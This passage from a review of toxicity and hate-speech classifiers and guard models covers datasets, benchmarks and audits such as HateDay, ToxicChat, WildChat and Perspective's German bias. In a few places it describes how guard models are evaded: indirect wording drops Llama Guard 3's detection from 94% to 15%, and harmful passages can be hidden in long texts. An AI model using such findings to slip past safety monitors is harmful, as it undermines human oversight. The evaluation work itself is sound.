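One error was that OpenAI's model sometimes labelled "all immigrants." as hateful. Its training data included 21 examples with that phrase from the HateCheck test suite, and 17 of them were labelled undesired, so the model learned to treat the phrase itself as evidence of hate.

OpenAI's remedy also used templates. It took patterns that tended to trigger hateful predictions, such as "[subject] is selfish", and filled the slot with either a group or an object. The example counted as hateful with "Latino" in the slot and safe with "black blanket". Markov and colleagues believed that this contrast taught the model that neither a group's name nor a negative word is enough on its own to make a text hateful.

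The published examples support only part of that explanation. A model can learn from them that an insulting adjective can be harmless when it describes a blanket, and that the word "black" can be harmless too. But every example that names a group is hateful, so a model could classify them correctly by treating "Latino" as a sign of hate. Jigsaw had earlier addressed this problem by adding harmless comments that contained the groups' names.

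The evidence for the remedy is also indirect. Markov and colleagues reported that it reduced the bias "to some degree", citing a rise in AUPRC for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. That measure covers all hateful content, so it could rise even if harmless mentions of a group scored as high as before. The figures also come from models without adversarial training, and the models with it showed no such gain.

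### OpenAI's later models

OpenAI has since retired all its text-only moderation models. It announced the retirement on 28 April 2025 and shut the models down on 27 October, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The replacement is the GPT-4o-based moderation model introduced in September 2024. GPT-4o is due to leave the API in January 2027, but the moderation model is not on OpenAI's November 2026 list of upcoming retirements. Since June 2026, developers have been able to get the moderation model's scores for both a prompt and the generated answer in a single request, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

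OpenAI reported results from an internal test in 40 languages when it introduced the model. The new model did 42% better than the old one overall and beat it in 98% of the languages. In Telugu, its score was 6.4 times as high. If that score was AUPRC, as the accompanying chart suggests, the old model's was at most 0.16, since the maximum is 1. OpenAI did not say whether the test texts came from live traffic.

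Progress on hate is less clear. In 2022, the model that Markov and colleagues described had an AUPRC of 0.797 for hateful content on OpenAI's public test set. The current model scores 0.790, according to a June 2026 document that links to the same data. The test may have changed, because the document also covers categories that did not exist in 2022. If the test is the same, the model has improved greatly on harassment, from 0.619 to 0.832, but not on hate.

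### Error rates by group

Neither 2022 study reports error rates by identity group on live traffic. Lees and colleagues computed BPSN and BNSP AUC only on template sentences, and their other group results came from the public comments in *WILDS*. Markov and colleagues described individual errors and a remedy.

The fairness section of OpenAI's 2026 document gives no results by group for the current model. It repeats the template remedy and the rise from 0.417 to 0.551, both of which come from a model that no longer exists.

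Other developers also tend to publish overall figures. *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (Yang and Grenon-Godbout, 2023) describes a classifier that the games company Ubisoft tested on multiplayer games. It flagged 82.1% of the players whom others had reported for their chat, with a precision of 90.0%. These figures do not show whose messages it wrongly flagged. Developers of systems that moderate video, sound and text together also still report and deploy them based on a single accuracy score, according to *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026).

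When a developer replaces a model, the overall score can stay almost the same while results for particular groups get worse. A study on Jigsaw's own research list found that distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, often have identity bias problems that are easy to miss. Jigsaw hoped to move Perspective to the smaller UTC model to save time. The average AUCs of 0.910 and 0.919 suggest that performance would drop only slightly, but they don't show which groups would be affected.

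Twitter published a test by group on its own traffic. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) audited the model Twitter used to detect English tweets on the margins of abuse. Twitter stopped recommending tweets that scored above a threshold to people who did not follow the author, and it also used the scores to help rank replies, but the model did not remove tweets.

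Most tests for identity bias begin with a list of groups, which can leave out groups the testers did not think of. The Twitter team instead began with the model's mistakes. Five people had labelled each tweet in its sample, so the team knew which ones the model had wrongly flagged. It then trained a simple second model to predict those false positives from the words in a tweet, and examined the 350 of 6,313 words that predicted them most strongly.

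The list included many of the terms that Jigsaw already tested, such as "gay", "muslim", "black" and "deaf". It also included "girl", "islam" and "POC" (people of colour), reclaimed slurs, and words common in counter-speech, such as "racist". Many of the other words, such as "republican", "vote" and the names of politicians, had nothing to do with marginalised groups. A strong link with false positives does not by itself show that the model treated a word unfairly, because people may argue more heatedly about some subjects.

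The team therefore measured subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC for each keyword on tweets from February to May 2022. Because there were so many keywords, it used the corrected variance that Lum and colleagues proposed to summarise the differences between them. Adding about 36,000 non-abusive and 8,000 abusive tweets to the training data improved the fairness measures without a large loss in overall performance.

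The test tweets were harder to classify than the model's usual traffic, so these AUCs do not exactly describe its performance on that traffic. The test set combined a random sample, weighted by views, with tweets that the model had scored highly or that users were likely to report. Many of the latter were harmless tweets that looked abusive.

Even Twitter had trouble finding enough abusive tweets about each subject. One test set in the study had 20,770 non-abusive tweets and 916 abusive ones. A word that appears in 1% of each kind would be in about 208 non-abusive tweets and nine abusive ones. That is enough non-abusive tweets for a rough BPSN AUC, but too few abusive ones to tell whether the model misses abuse that contains the word. Yee and colleagues also tried the average equality gaps and found that the confidence intervals for toxic tweets were too wide to be very useful.

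## Samples of real use that outsiders can check

Researchers without access to a company's traffic have to find real texts that are public. They can randomly sample social media posts. Conversations with chat assistants are private, so researchers depend on people who agreed to share theirs, often in return for free use of a chatbot. Anyone can download these samples and repeat a test on them, which nobody outside Jigsaw or OpenAI can do with those companies' production sets.

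### HateDay

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, started with an archive of all tweets from the 24 hours beginning on 21 September 2022, about 375 million posts by 40 million users. They left out retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random in each of eight languages, plus another 20,000 each from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, where people tweet mainly in English. The archive's makers had collected each tweet ten minutes after it appeared, which left Twitter little time to remove any.

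Three people labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided the label. A hateful tweet attacks a person or group for a characteristic such as race or gender. An offensive tweet contains insults, threats or swearing but no such attack. Each team first practised on batches of 100 posts until its agreement reached 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three labellers then agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, although high agreement is easy to reach when most tweets are plainly neutral. Hateful tweets averaged 0.7% of the total, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

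The researchers tested Perspective's identity attack score, up to five of the most downloaded open classifiers for each language, and two language models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. They ran the same models on academic hate speech data sets and on HateCheck. They measured average precision, a way of calculating AUPRC. Across all models, languages and countries, it was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic data and 9.4% on HateDay.

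The table shows average precision in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals for HateDay. HateCheck has no Indonesian or Turkish version, and Perspective does not support Turkish.

| Language | Perspective, academic data | Perspective, HateCheck | Perspective, HateDay | Best open classifier, HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.7 | 89.6 | 10.2 ± 5.6 | 5.8 ± 3.0 |
| English | 52.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 ± 3.5 | 9.0 ± 3.9 |
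| French | 40.1 | 96.9 | 37.7 ± 6.0 | 16.0 ± 4.2 |
| German | 53.6 | 96.0 | 18.8 ± 4.4 | 19.3 ± 5.0 |
| Indonesian | 65.5 | – | 11.1 ± 5.9 | 3.5 ± 2.3 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 94.6 | 14.5 ± 6.9 | 3.1 ± 1.7 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 96.0 | 34.1 ± 6.2 | 11.6 ± 3.3 |
| Turkish | 31.4 | – | 6.5 ± 3.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |

(For English academic data, the paper gives both 52.9 and 58.9.)

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that academic data sets greatly overestimate how well classifiers detect hate in practice. That is right for precision, but a lower AUPRC on real tweets doesn't show that the classifiers rank them much worse, because AUPRC falls as hateful texts become rarer. HateCheck inflates this measure because about 69% of its English cases are hateful. Random scores would get an average precision of about 69% on those cases, and one of the open English classifiers scored 65.9%.

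The amount of human review needed to find hate gives a better idea of how well the classifiers rank tweets. If moderators read the 1% of tweets that the best classifiers scored highest, they would find 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages and countries. If they read the top 10%, they would find 70% to 90% in most, though only 40% in Turkish. If they read a random 10%, they would find about 10% of the hate, so these classifiers rank far better than chance.

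They are still expensive to use. The share of tweets that moderators must read is

$$S = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{precision}}.$$

If 0.7% of tweets are hateful and moderators must read 10% of all tweets to find 80% of the hateful ones, precision is 5.6%, and they read about 17 other tweets for each hateful one. Ten percent of that day's English tweets was 5.1 million.

The best classifier in each language scored an average of 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across the other three. French and Spanish account for most of that gap. English, at 10.1%, did no better than Arabic or Indonesian. The intervals are wide because the samples contain so few hateful tweets (31 in the Kenyan sample). In Arabic, English and German, they are too wide to show whether Perspective or the best open classifier did better.

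Results also varied between countries that share a language. Perspective scored 42.9% on Indian tweets, 12.3% on American ones, 9.1% on Kenyan ones and 8.6% on Nigerian ones. A classifier built for Nigerian Twitter scored 30.9% on the Nigerian sample, but it had an advantage because HateDay's labelling guidelines drew partly on the definition used to train it.

The two language models did worst, with averages no higher than 7.6% in any language. This is weak evidence against using language models for the task. The researchers asked each model for a yes-or-no answer three times per tweet and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. Each tweet could therefore get only one of four scores, which created many ties and lowered average precision. Both models were also small, and neither is current.

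### What the classifiers got wrong

Offensive tweets caused many of the false alarms. They made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in an average sample, and they outnumbered hateful tweets among the very highest scores in the Arabic, English, Portuguese, United States and Kenya data. Offensive tweets are also much more common than hateful ones, for example 2.5 times as common in French and 19 times in Portuguese. A site that removes insults as well as hate would count many of these flags as correct.

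Some high-scoring neutral tweets quoted hate speech, including one that asked who had called Ukrainians subhuman. Others were replies that might have been hateful in context, but the labellers could not see the conversations.

To study the hate that classifiers missed, the researchers looked at hateful tweets that scored outside the top 1%. Attacks on political groups were over-represented among these tweets in ten of the twelve samples, and attacks based on gender in seven. Attacks based on religion were under-represented in ten samples, and attacks based on race in eight. Academic data sets have roughly the opposite emphasis. Political hate is much more common in HateDay than in the academic data for two-thirds of the languages and countries, and it makes up 66% of the hate in the German sample.

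Classifiers performed better where the targets of hate in the academic data more closely matched those in the tweets (a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve samples). The number of labelled examples had no significant correlation with performance. This suggests that developers should collect examples of neglected targets before adding more examples of targets already covered. But there were only twelve samples, and the prevalence of hate may explain part of the pattern, because more hate raises average precision by itself. India, for example, had both a close match and the most hate.

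Differing definitions may also explain the political misses. HateDay counts "Greens are vermin" as hateful. Tonneau and colleagues chose academic data sets for India, Nigeria and Kenya using the United Nations definition, which lists traits such as religion, race and gender, then "other identity factor", but does not mention politics. If a classifier's policy leaves out political groups, a low hate score for that tweet is correct. Rescoring the classifiers with political attacks counted as merely offensive would show how much of the gap remains.

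HateDay labels which groups the hateful tweets attack, so it can show which attacks classifiers miss. It doesn't label which groups the harmless tweets mention, so it can't show whether classifiers wrongly flag mentions of some groups more than others. Since the labelled tweets are public, other researchers could measure these false positive rates with little effort by searching the harmless tweets for group names.

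### Bluesky's open stream

The Twitter archive covers a single day, but the social network Bluesky publishes its posts and moderation labels as open streams, so outsiders can draw a new random sample whenever they like. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) read 1,000 random posts from 2025 and judged 27 of them unsafe. Bluesky had labelled six of the 27, a recall of 22%, although with so few unsafe posts the true figure could be between 9% and 42%.

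Ten of the 27 posts were of kinds that Bluesky labels automatically, such as sexual and graphic images, and Bluesky had labelled six of them. It had labelled none of the other 17, which were in categories that rely more on human moderators, such as rudeness, intolerance and threats. Moderators usually see such posts only if someone reports them. The result is for a whole moderation service that also covers images, rather than for a text classifier, but it suggests that most of the verbal abuse in a random sample goes unlabelled.

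To measure precision, Singh and colleagues read another 1,000 posts, divided almost equally among nine of Bluesky's labels, and agreed with 83.7% of the decisions. They agreed with only 51% of the "rude" labels and 67% of the "intolerant" ones, partly because they judged replies without seeing the rest of the conversation. Weighting each label by how often it is used would raise the overall figure to about 95%, because about 70% of the labelled posts are pornography and the researchers agreed with every pornography label.

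### ToxicChat

In *ToxicChat* (2023), Lin, Wang and colleagues built an early test set from the first messages of real conversations on the public demo of Vicuna, an open language model, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. The set has 10,166 prompts, more than 99% of them in English. About 7.1% are toxic, including jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules.

Four of the researchers labelled the prompts. To save work, they treated any prompt that Perspective scored below about 0.04 as non-toxic without reading it. In a trial, this rule would have missed one of 48 toxic prompts.

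The table compares two commercial services with versions of the language model RoBERTa trained on different data.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 90.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 84.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 |
| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw's comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa trained on six older data sets | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 |
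| RoBERTa trained on half of ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 |

Lin and colleagues attributed the poor results to the difference between social media and chat. People post opinions on social media but give chatbots questions and instructions, and a request for abusive or sexual text can be politely worded.

For Perspective, the threshold was also a large part of the problem. Nearly all the toxic prompts in the trial scored above 0.04, but very few in the test scored above 0.7. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, but a threshold of 0.04 would have flagged 39% of the first batch of 7,599 prompts. The researchers could use Perspective's scores to decide which prompts to skip, but the scores weren't good enough for moderating the chatbot.

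*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) later reported that Perspective had a recall of 15.9% on ToxicChat and 86.2% on Jigsaw's own comments. The ToxicChat figure is well above Lin and colleagues' 2.7%, perhaps because of a different threshold, but the contrast between the two kinds of text is just as clear.

### Current guard models on the same prompts

Developers still test guard models on ToxicChat. The next table gives F1 scores from the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which compares the team's models with others, including PolyGuard, a 17-language model from Kumar and colleagues. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests for testing chatbots.

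| Guard model | ToxicChat | OpenAI's public test set | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 53.8 | 79.5 | 99.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 51.3 | 73.5 | 97.2 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 70.8 | 72.1 | 98.9 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 72.9 | 80.5 | 57.3 |
| NemoGuard (8B) | 75.6 | 81.0 | 75.2 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 71.5 | 74.1 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 68.9 | 68.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 82.8 | 81.3 | 98.5 |

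A guard model that flagged everything would score 100 on HarmBench, because every request in it is harmful. ToxicChat consists mostly of ordinary prompts, so false alarms lower the score, and no model comes close to 100. The two Llama Guard models score lowest on ToxicChat, although both score above 97 on HarmBench.

Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The choice of mode changes its ToxicChat score by 14 points. On Aegis, another set of prompts, strict mode scores 15 points higher. The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 over seven English prompt sets, using whichever mode did better on each set. Using the same mode for all seven gives an average of about 86 with either mode, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0. A company would need to label some of its own traffic to find out which mode works better on it.

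Some of the errors may come from ambiguous or wrong labels. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes another guard model, attributes a substantial share of that model's apparent mistakes on safety benchmarks to such labels. The model's own developers made that judgment, so it needs an independent check.

ToxicChat is too small to test classifiers thoroughly by identity group. It has about 720 toxic prompts, so a group named in 5% of them would appear in only 36.

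### Large logs without human labels

Much larger chat logs exist, but they lack human toxicity labels, so researchers can use them to measure how often a classifier flags messages but not how often it is right. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their conversations. They collected a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 and ran two classifiers on them. Detoxify, at a low threshold of 0.1, flagged 8.12% of users' messages and OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both.

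Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one of the two classifiers had flagged and found that most were toxic. If all of those messages were toxic, OpenAI's endpoint missed 42% of the toxic messages that at least one classifier flagged, and an unknown number that neither flagged.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains a million conversations from the Vicuna demo and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. Each message comes with the output of OpenAI's moderation endpoint, but testing a classifier against those outputs would measure only its agreement with OpenAI. The paper reports many potentially harmful conversations that the endpoint did not flag, and it describes a test built from 110 such messages. That test can compare other models with each other but not with OpenAI's endpoint, because it contains only messages the endpoint missed.

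Logs like these are more useful for measuring false alarms, because most of their messages are harmless. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set the thresholds of several safety monitors, including guard models, so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 benign WildChat prompts. At its threshold, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of 647 harmful requests when they were worded bluntly, but only 15% when they were worded indirectly. Karne reports that the results also held with thresholds set on LMSYS-Chat-1M. But both logs come from public chatbots of about the same period, so a threshold set on either could be wrong for a bank's help desk.

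Thresholds set on artificial conversations can cause many false alarms on real ones. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested detectors on about 1,000 real conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats. One detector wrongly flagged 11.6% of them with a threshold set on the first version of a benchmark, and 20.0% with one set on a paraphrased version. Two others flagged none. The researchers had first removed conversations containing known unsafe keywords, which probably also removed many of the harmless conversations most likely to cause false alarms.

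### Languages

Only 53% of the messages in WildChat are in English, but published comparisons of guard models by language mostly use translated test sets. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that on translated chatbot responses, WildGuard's F1 fell from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, scored 78.4 in English and 77.2 in Arabic.

Translation keeps the content the same, so the drop for WildGuard comes from the language or from errors in translation. But a model that handles translations may still fail on what people write in their own language. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that the same Qwen3Guard model, in loose mode, scored 84 on translated prompts and 52 on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts collected in many languages. The two sets also differ in content, so language alone may not explain the gap.

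WildChat records each user's country and, where possible, state. A tester who had human labels for a sample of its messages could compare false positive rates between regions. This would come closer to testing how classifiers treat different groups of writers.

### Who is in the logs

People who use a free research chatbot are not typical users of chat assistants. OpenAI's endpoint classed 88.5% of the toxic user messages in WildChat as sexual, so the log contains relatively little hate or harassment. A few people also sent the same prompts many times. Zhao and colleagues counted one jailbreak prompt 3,903 times from only 211 users, so a guard model tested on the log gains thousands of correct answers if it recognises that prompt.

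LMSYS-Chat-1M has a similar problem. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the dataset's conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models, often starting with adversarial or explicit prompts.

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid such artificial settings in *ShareChat* by using the Internet Archive to find 142,808 conversations that people had shared by public link from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. OpenAI's endpoint flagged 2.9% of users' messages, less than half the WildChat rate. Yan and colleagues present the lower toxicity as a strength of the data set, but people are probably less willing to publish a link to an abusive or sexual conversation, so the true rate on these services could easily be higher.

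The rate for users' messages also varied by service, from 1.3% on Perplexity to 4.0% on Grok. For the chatbots' replies, the ranking of services depended on the classifier. OpenAI's endpoint flagged Grok's replies about twice as often as Claude's (6.3% against 3.1%), but Detoxify flagged Claude's more often (6.4% against 3.7%). The Claude sample is small, however.

### Ageing and contamination

HateDay covers tweets from a single day. Russia announced a partial mobilisation for its war in Ukraine that day, which probably affected what people argued about, and Twitter changed owners five weeks later. The sample is still useful for comparing classifiers on the same tweets, but its prevalence figures may not describe the platform today.

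Chat has changed faster. Users' messages averaged 296 tokens in the first WildChat release and, according to Yan and colleagues, 1,993 in a later release of 3.2 million conversations. A few very long messages could account for much of the increase, but guard models have trouble with long messages, as Chen and colleagues found when they hid harmful passages in long texts. A good score on the short prompts of spring 2023 is therefore weak evidence of how well a guard model handles current use.

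Once a sample is public, developers can also train on it. Training on half of ToxicChat gave the 2023 RoBERTa model an F1 of 72.1 on the other half. That was 29 points higher than training on six older data sets, and about as good as several of the much larger guard models tested in 2025. Part of that gain is legitimate, because the model learned what chat prompts look like. But Lin and colleagues split the prompts at random, so copies of a popular jailbreak could be in both halves. Readers therefore can't interpret a guard model's score in the seventies without knowing whether it was trained on ToxicChat.

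Training data can overlap with a benchmark indirectly. Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard on conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The latter includes chats from the Vicuna demo in April 2023, when people were writing many of ToxicChat's prompts there. PolyGuard's score of 71.5 on ToxicChat is unremarkable, so any overlap does not seem to have helped it much. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that guard models' performance fell by up to 57.2% when they were tested on new prompts instead of public ones, and suggests contamination as a possible cause. The new prompts may also have been harder.

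The classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested in August 2024 could not have learned from HateDay's labels, which were not yet public, but later models could have. The surest way to rule this out is to test a model on texts written after its release. Bluesky's stream supplies new social media posts for such tests, but somebody has to label each new sample. At the rate Singh and colleagues found, finding 200 unsafe posts would mean labeling about 7,400 posts.

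## Outside audits of commercial APIs and of their changes over time

If a company keeps its classifier private, a fresh sample of public text is of limited use to outsiders. They can still send texts to the API and study the scores, a method known as a black-box audit. An audit can show which mistakes a service makes, but seldom why, and its results may no longer hold after the company updates the model.

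### Five services on four data sets

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial services. Their English texts came from four public data sets. Civil Comments and HateXplain consist largely of open abuse and harmless text. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen contain more implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs or threats. A language model wrote part of ToxiGen. The researchers ran the main tests in March and April 2024, repeated them that summer, and got consistent results.

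Each table cell gives the percentage of harmless texts the service flagged, then the percentage of hateful or toxic texts it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
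| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

OpenAI's 33.2% on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. The paper also reports 70.3% accuracy, which on a balanced data set would mean the endpoint missed about 54% of the hateful statements.

If 8% of comments were toxic, as in Civil Comments as a whole, about two-thirds of Perspective's flags on that dataset would be correct, compared with one in eight of Google's. Both estimates are optimistic because the auditors used only comments on which all raters agreed. Civil Comments may also overstate Perspective's accuracy, since Jigsaw published the data. Perspective's AUC was 0.97 on that dataset and between 0.70 and 0.83 on the others. Amazon's scores show the same pattern, so Amazon may have trained on Civil Comments too.

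Some of the errors come from the threshold, which was apparently 0.5. Perspective missed three-quarters of ToxiGen's hateful statements, but its AUC of 0.83 was higher than Amazon's 0.79. A lower threshold would have caught many more of these statements but also raised more false alarms. Google's service had an AUC between 0.52 and 0.67 on all four sets, so no threshold would make it accurate.

### Differences between groups

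The auditors compared groups by pinned AUC. They had balanced toxic and harmless texts within each group, which avoids the measure's main weakness. The table gives the results for Civil Comments.

| Group mentioned | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQIA+ | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Black | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Muslim | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
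| Jewish | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Asian | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Female | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Latinx | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Disabled | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective all did worst on comments about LGBTQIA+, Black and Muslim people. In the paper's summary of all the data sets, however, the services were second most accurate on texts about Black people. The order of the groups depends heavily on the texts. On HateXplain, for example, OpenAI and Amazon did best on posts about LGBTQIA+ people.

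Some differences were extreme. On ToxiGen, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

To isolate the effect of a group's name, Hartmann and colleagues swapped terms for marginalised groups with terms for the corresponding majority in about 35,000 pairs of sentences. They kept the sign of each difference, so the results show which term scored higher. Sentences with "gay" averaged 0.24 higher than their counterparts, while the gap for the broader label "LGBTQ+" was only 0.05. Terms for Latinx people usually scored lower than "white". OpenAI's endpoint had the smallest gaps overall. Amazon's had the largest, for Muslim and Jewish terms in non-hateful sentences. Those gaps vanished in hateful sentences, probably because other words had already pushed the score close to its maximum.

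### Counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and implicit hate

The auditors also looked for the words behind each service's errors on HateXplain and ToxiGen. They used SHAP, a method that hides different combinations of words and credits each word with its average effect on the score. Suppose "gay people" scores 0.5, "gay" alone 0.6, "people" alone 0.1, and the text with both words hidden 0.1. Revealing "gay" raises the score by 0.5 if "people" is hidden and by 0.4 if it is visible, so "gay" gets a credit of 0.45. A text of 20 words has more than a million such combinations, so the software estimates the credits from a sample. Even so, this part of the audit took two weeks of continuous requests to Perspective and to Microsoft.

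Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" contributed strongly to false alarms. Positive words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores of hateful texts that the services missed. This analysis covered only errors, and ToxiGen consists of statements about groups, so group names would be common in its false alarms even if they had no effect on the scores. The sentence swaps are better evidence that the names themselves raise the scores.

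Two of the researchers then read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses and assigned a cause to each. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of each service's false alarms. Reclaimed slurs made up 10% for OpenAI, 6% for Amazon and 4% for Microsoft, but none for Google or Perspective. Neutral sentences that merely named a group made up a larger share for most services, from 6% for Perspective to 27% for Microsoft.

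These are shares of the errors, not error rates. If 9% of a service's false alarms are counter-speech, the service might be flagging nearly all the counter-speech in the data or very little of it. The functional tests in HateCheck measure this more directly. The paper's conclusion that the services over-moderate reclaimed slurs fits some services better than others.

Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses. One ToxiGen statement, for example, links a person's worth to the melanin in their skin, without naming a group or using a slur. In another 8% to 15% of misses, the text referred to its target by an unusual or disguised name. Hartmann and colleagues attribute both kinds of error to reliance on group names, which leads a service to flag harmless texts that contain these names and miss hateful texts that don't.

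Some of the errors counted in the audit may also come from wrong labels. The two readers disagreed with the data set's label, or were unsure about it, in 11% to 24% of the false alarms and 19% to 30% of the misses. OpenAI has since retired the model the audit tested, so the audit's results for that model do not describe the current endpoint.

Later audits have found similar gaps. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) used bots to test AutoMod, Twitch's chat filter. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged only 22% of hateful messages, and only 6.8% of those in two sets of implicit hate. *HateBench* (2025) found that detectors performed worse on hate speech written by newer language models. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) audited both classifiers and Twitter's enforcement, and used simulations to estimate how many human moderators are needed to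 reduce users' exposure to hate.

### Perspective's German scores

The five-service audit used only English. *Toxic Bias* examined Perspective in other languages, starting with 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries. Tweets from Germany, Austria and Switzerland had a median toxicity score of 0.075, compared with 0.023 for the other countries. Taken alone, this difference could mean that people in German-speaking countries write more toxic tweets.

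To check, the researchers machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The median score was 0.132 for the German tweets and 0.012 for the translations. In a random sample of 10,000 tweets, the German version scored higher than its translation by a median of 0.085.

Perspective itself, rather than translation software toning down insults and slang, seems to account for the lower English scores. Italian tweets scored about the same after translation into English. The researchers also translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English, and the German versions again scored higher. If translation were removing the toxicity, it should have lowered the German scores as well.

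The German scores also repeated unusually often. More than 10% of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries matched one of ten values to eight decimal places. No value was nearly as common elsewhere. The researchers ruled out umlauts as the cause and found no words that explained the pattern. Similar spikes appeared in German Wikipedia summaries that they scored in late 2023, about a year after the first tweets, so Jigsaw had apparently not fixed the fault.

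At a threshold of 0.7, a site would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English translation. The paper also reports that the gap between the two versions grows with the German score (a correlation of 0.9), but part of that is a statistical artefact, because tweets chosen for high scores in one language tend to score lower in the other even without bias. The count of removals doesn't have this problem, because it applies the same threshold to each version separately.

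Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the study can't show how well Perspective separates toxic German tweets from harmless ones. A German newspaper might correct much of the problem by raising its threshold, but the bias is a bigger problem for researchers who compare countries. *Toxic Bias* cites a study of QAnon messages on Telegram that used Perspective and found German messages more toxic than English ones, a result the bias could have produced.

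Scores could be too low in other languages. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, by Hartmann and colleagues, cites a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

### When the model changes

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without publicly naming the versions, and told users it could not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of whether language models produce toxic text. Its makers had taken about 100,000 sentences from the web, split each into a prompt and a continuation, and scored them with Perspective in 2020 or earlier.

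When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They describe this as a 49% drop, although those counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way.

Many of the changes were corrections. The toxicity score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for a question about developing an "IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores rose sharply for several prompts with unusual compound swear words. A moderator would welcome such an update, but a researcher could mistake its effect on scores for an improvement in a language model.

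The fall probably overstates how much more lenient Perspective had become on ordinary text. RealToxicityPrompts had selected equal numbers of sentences from four score ranges, including 25,000 that scored 0.75 or more. Sentences that score this high are rare on the web, so the top range would have included many harmless ones that the old model had scored too high and that almost any new version would score lower.

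Selection can't explain all of it, however. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored texts generated with UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, only months after its developers had published their results. The same texts' expected maximum toxicity, the average of the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%.

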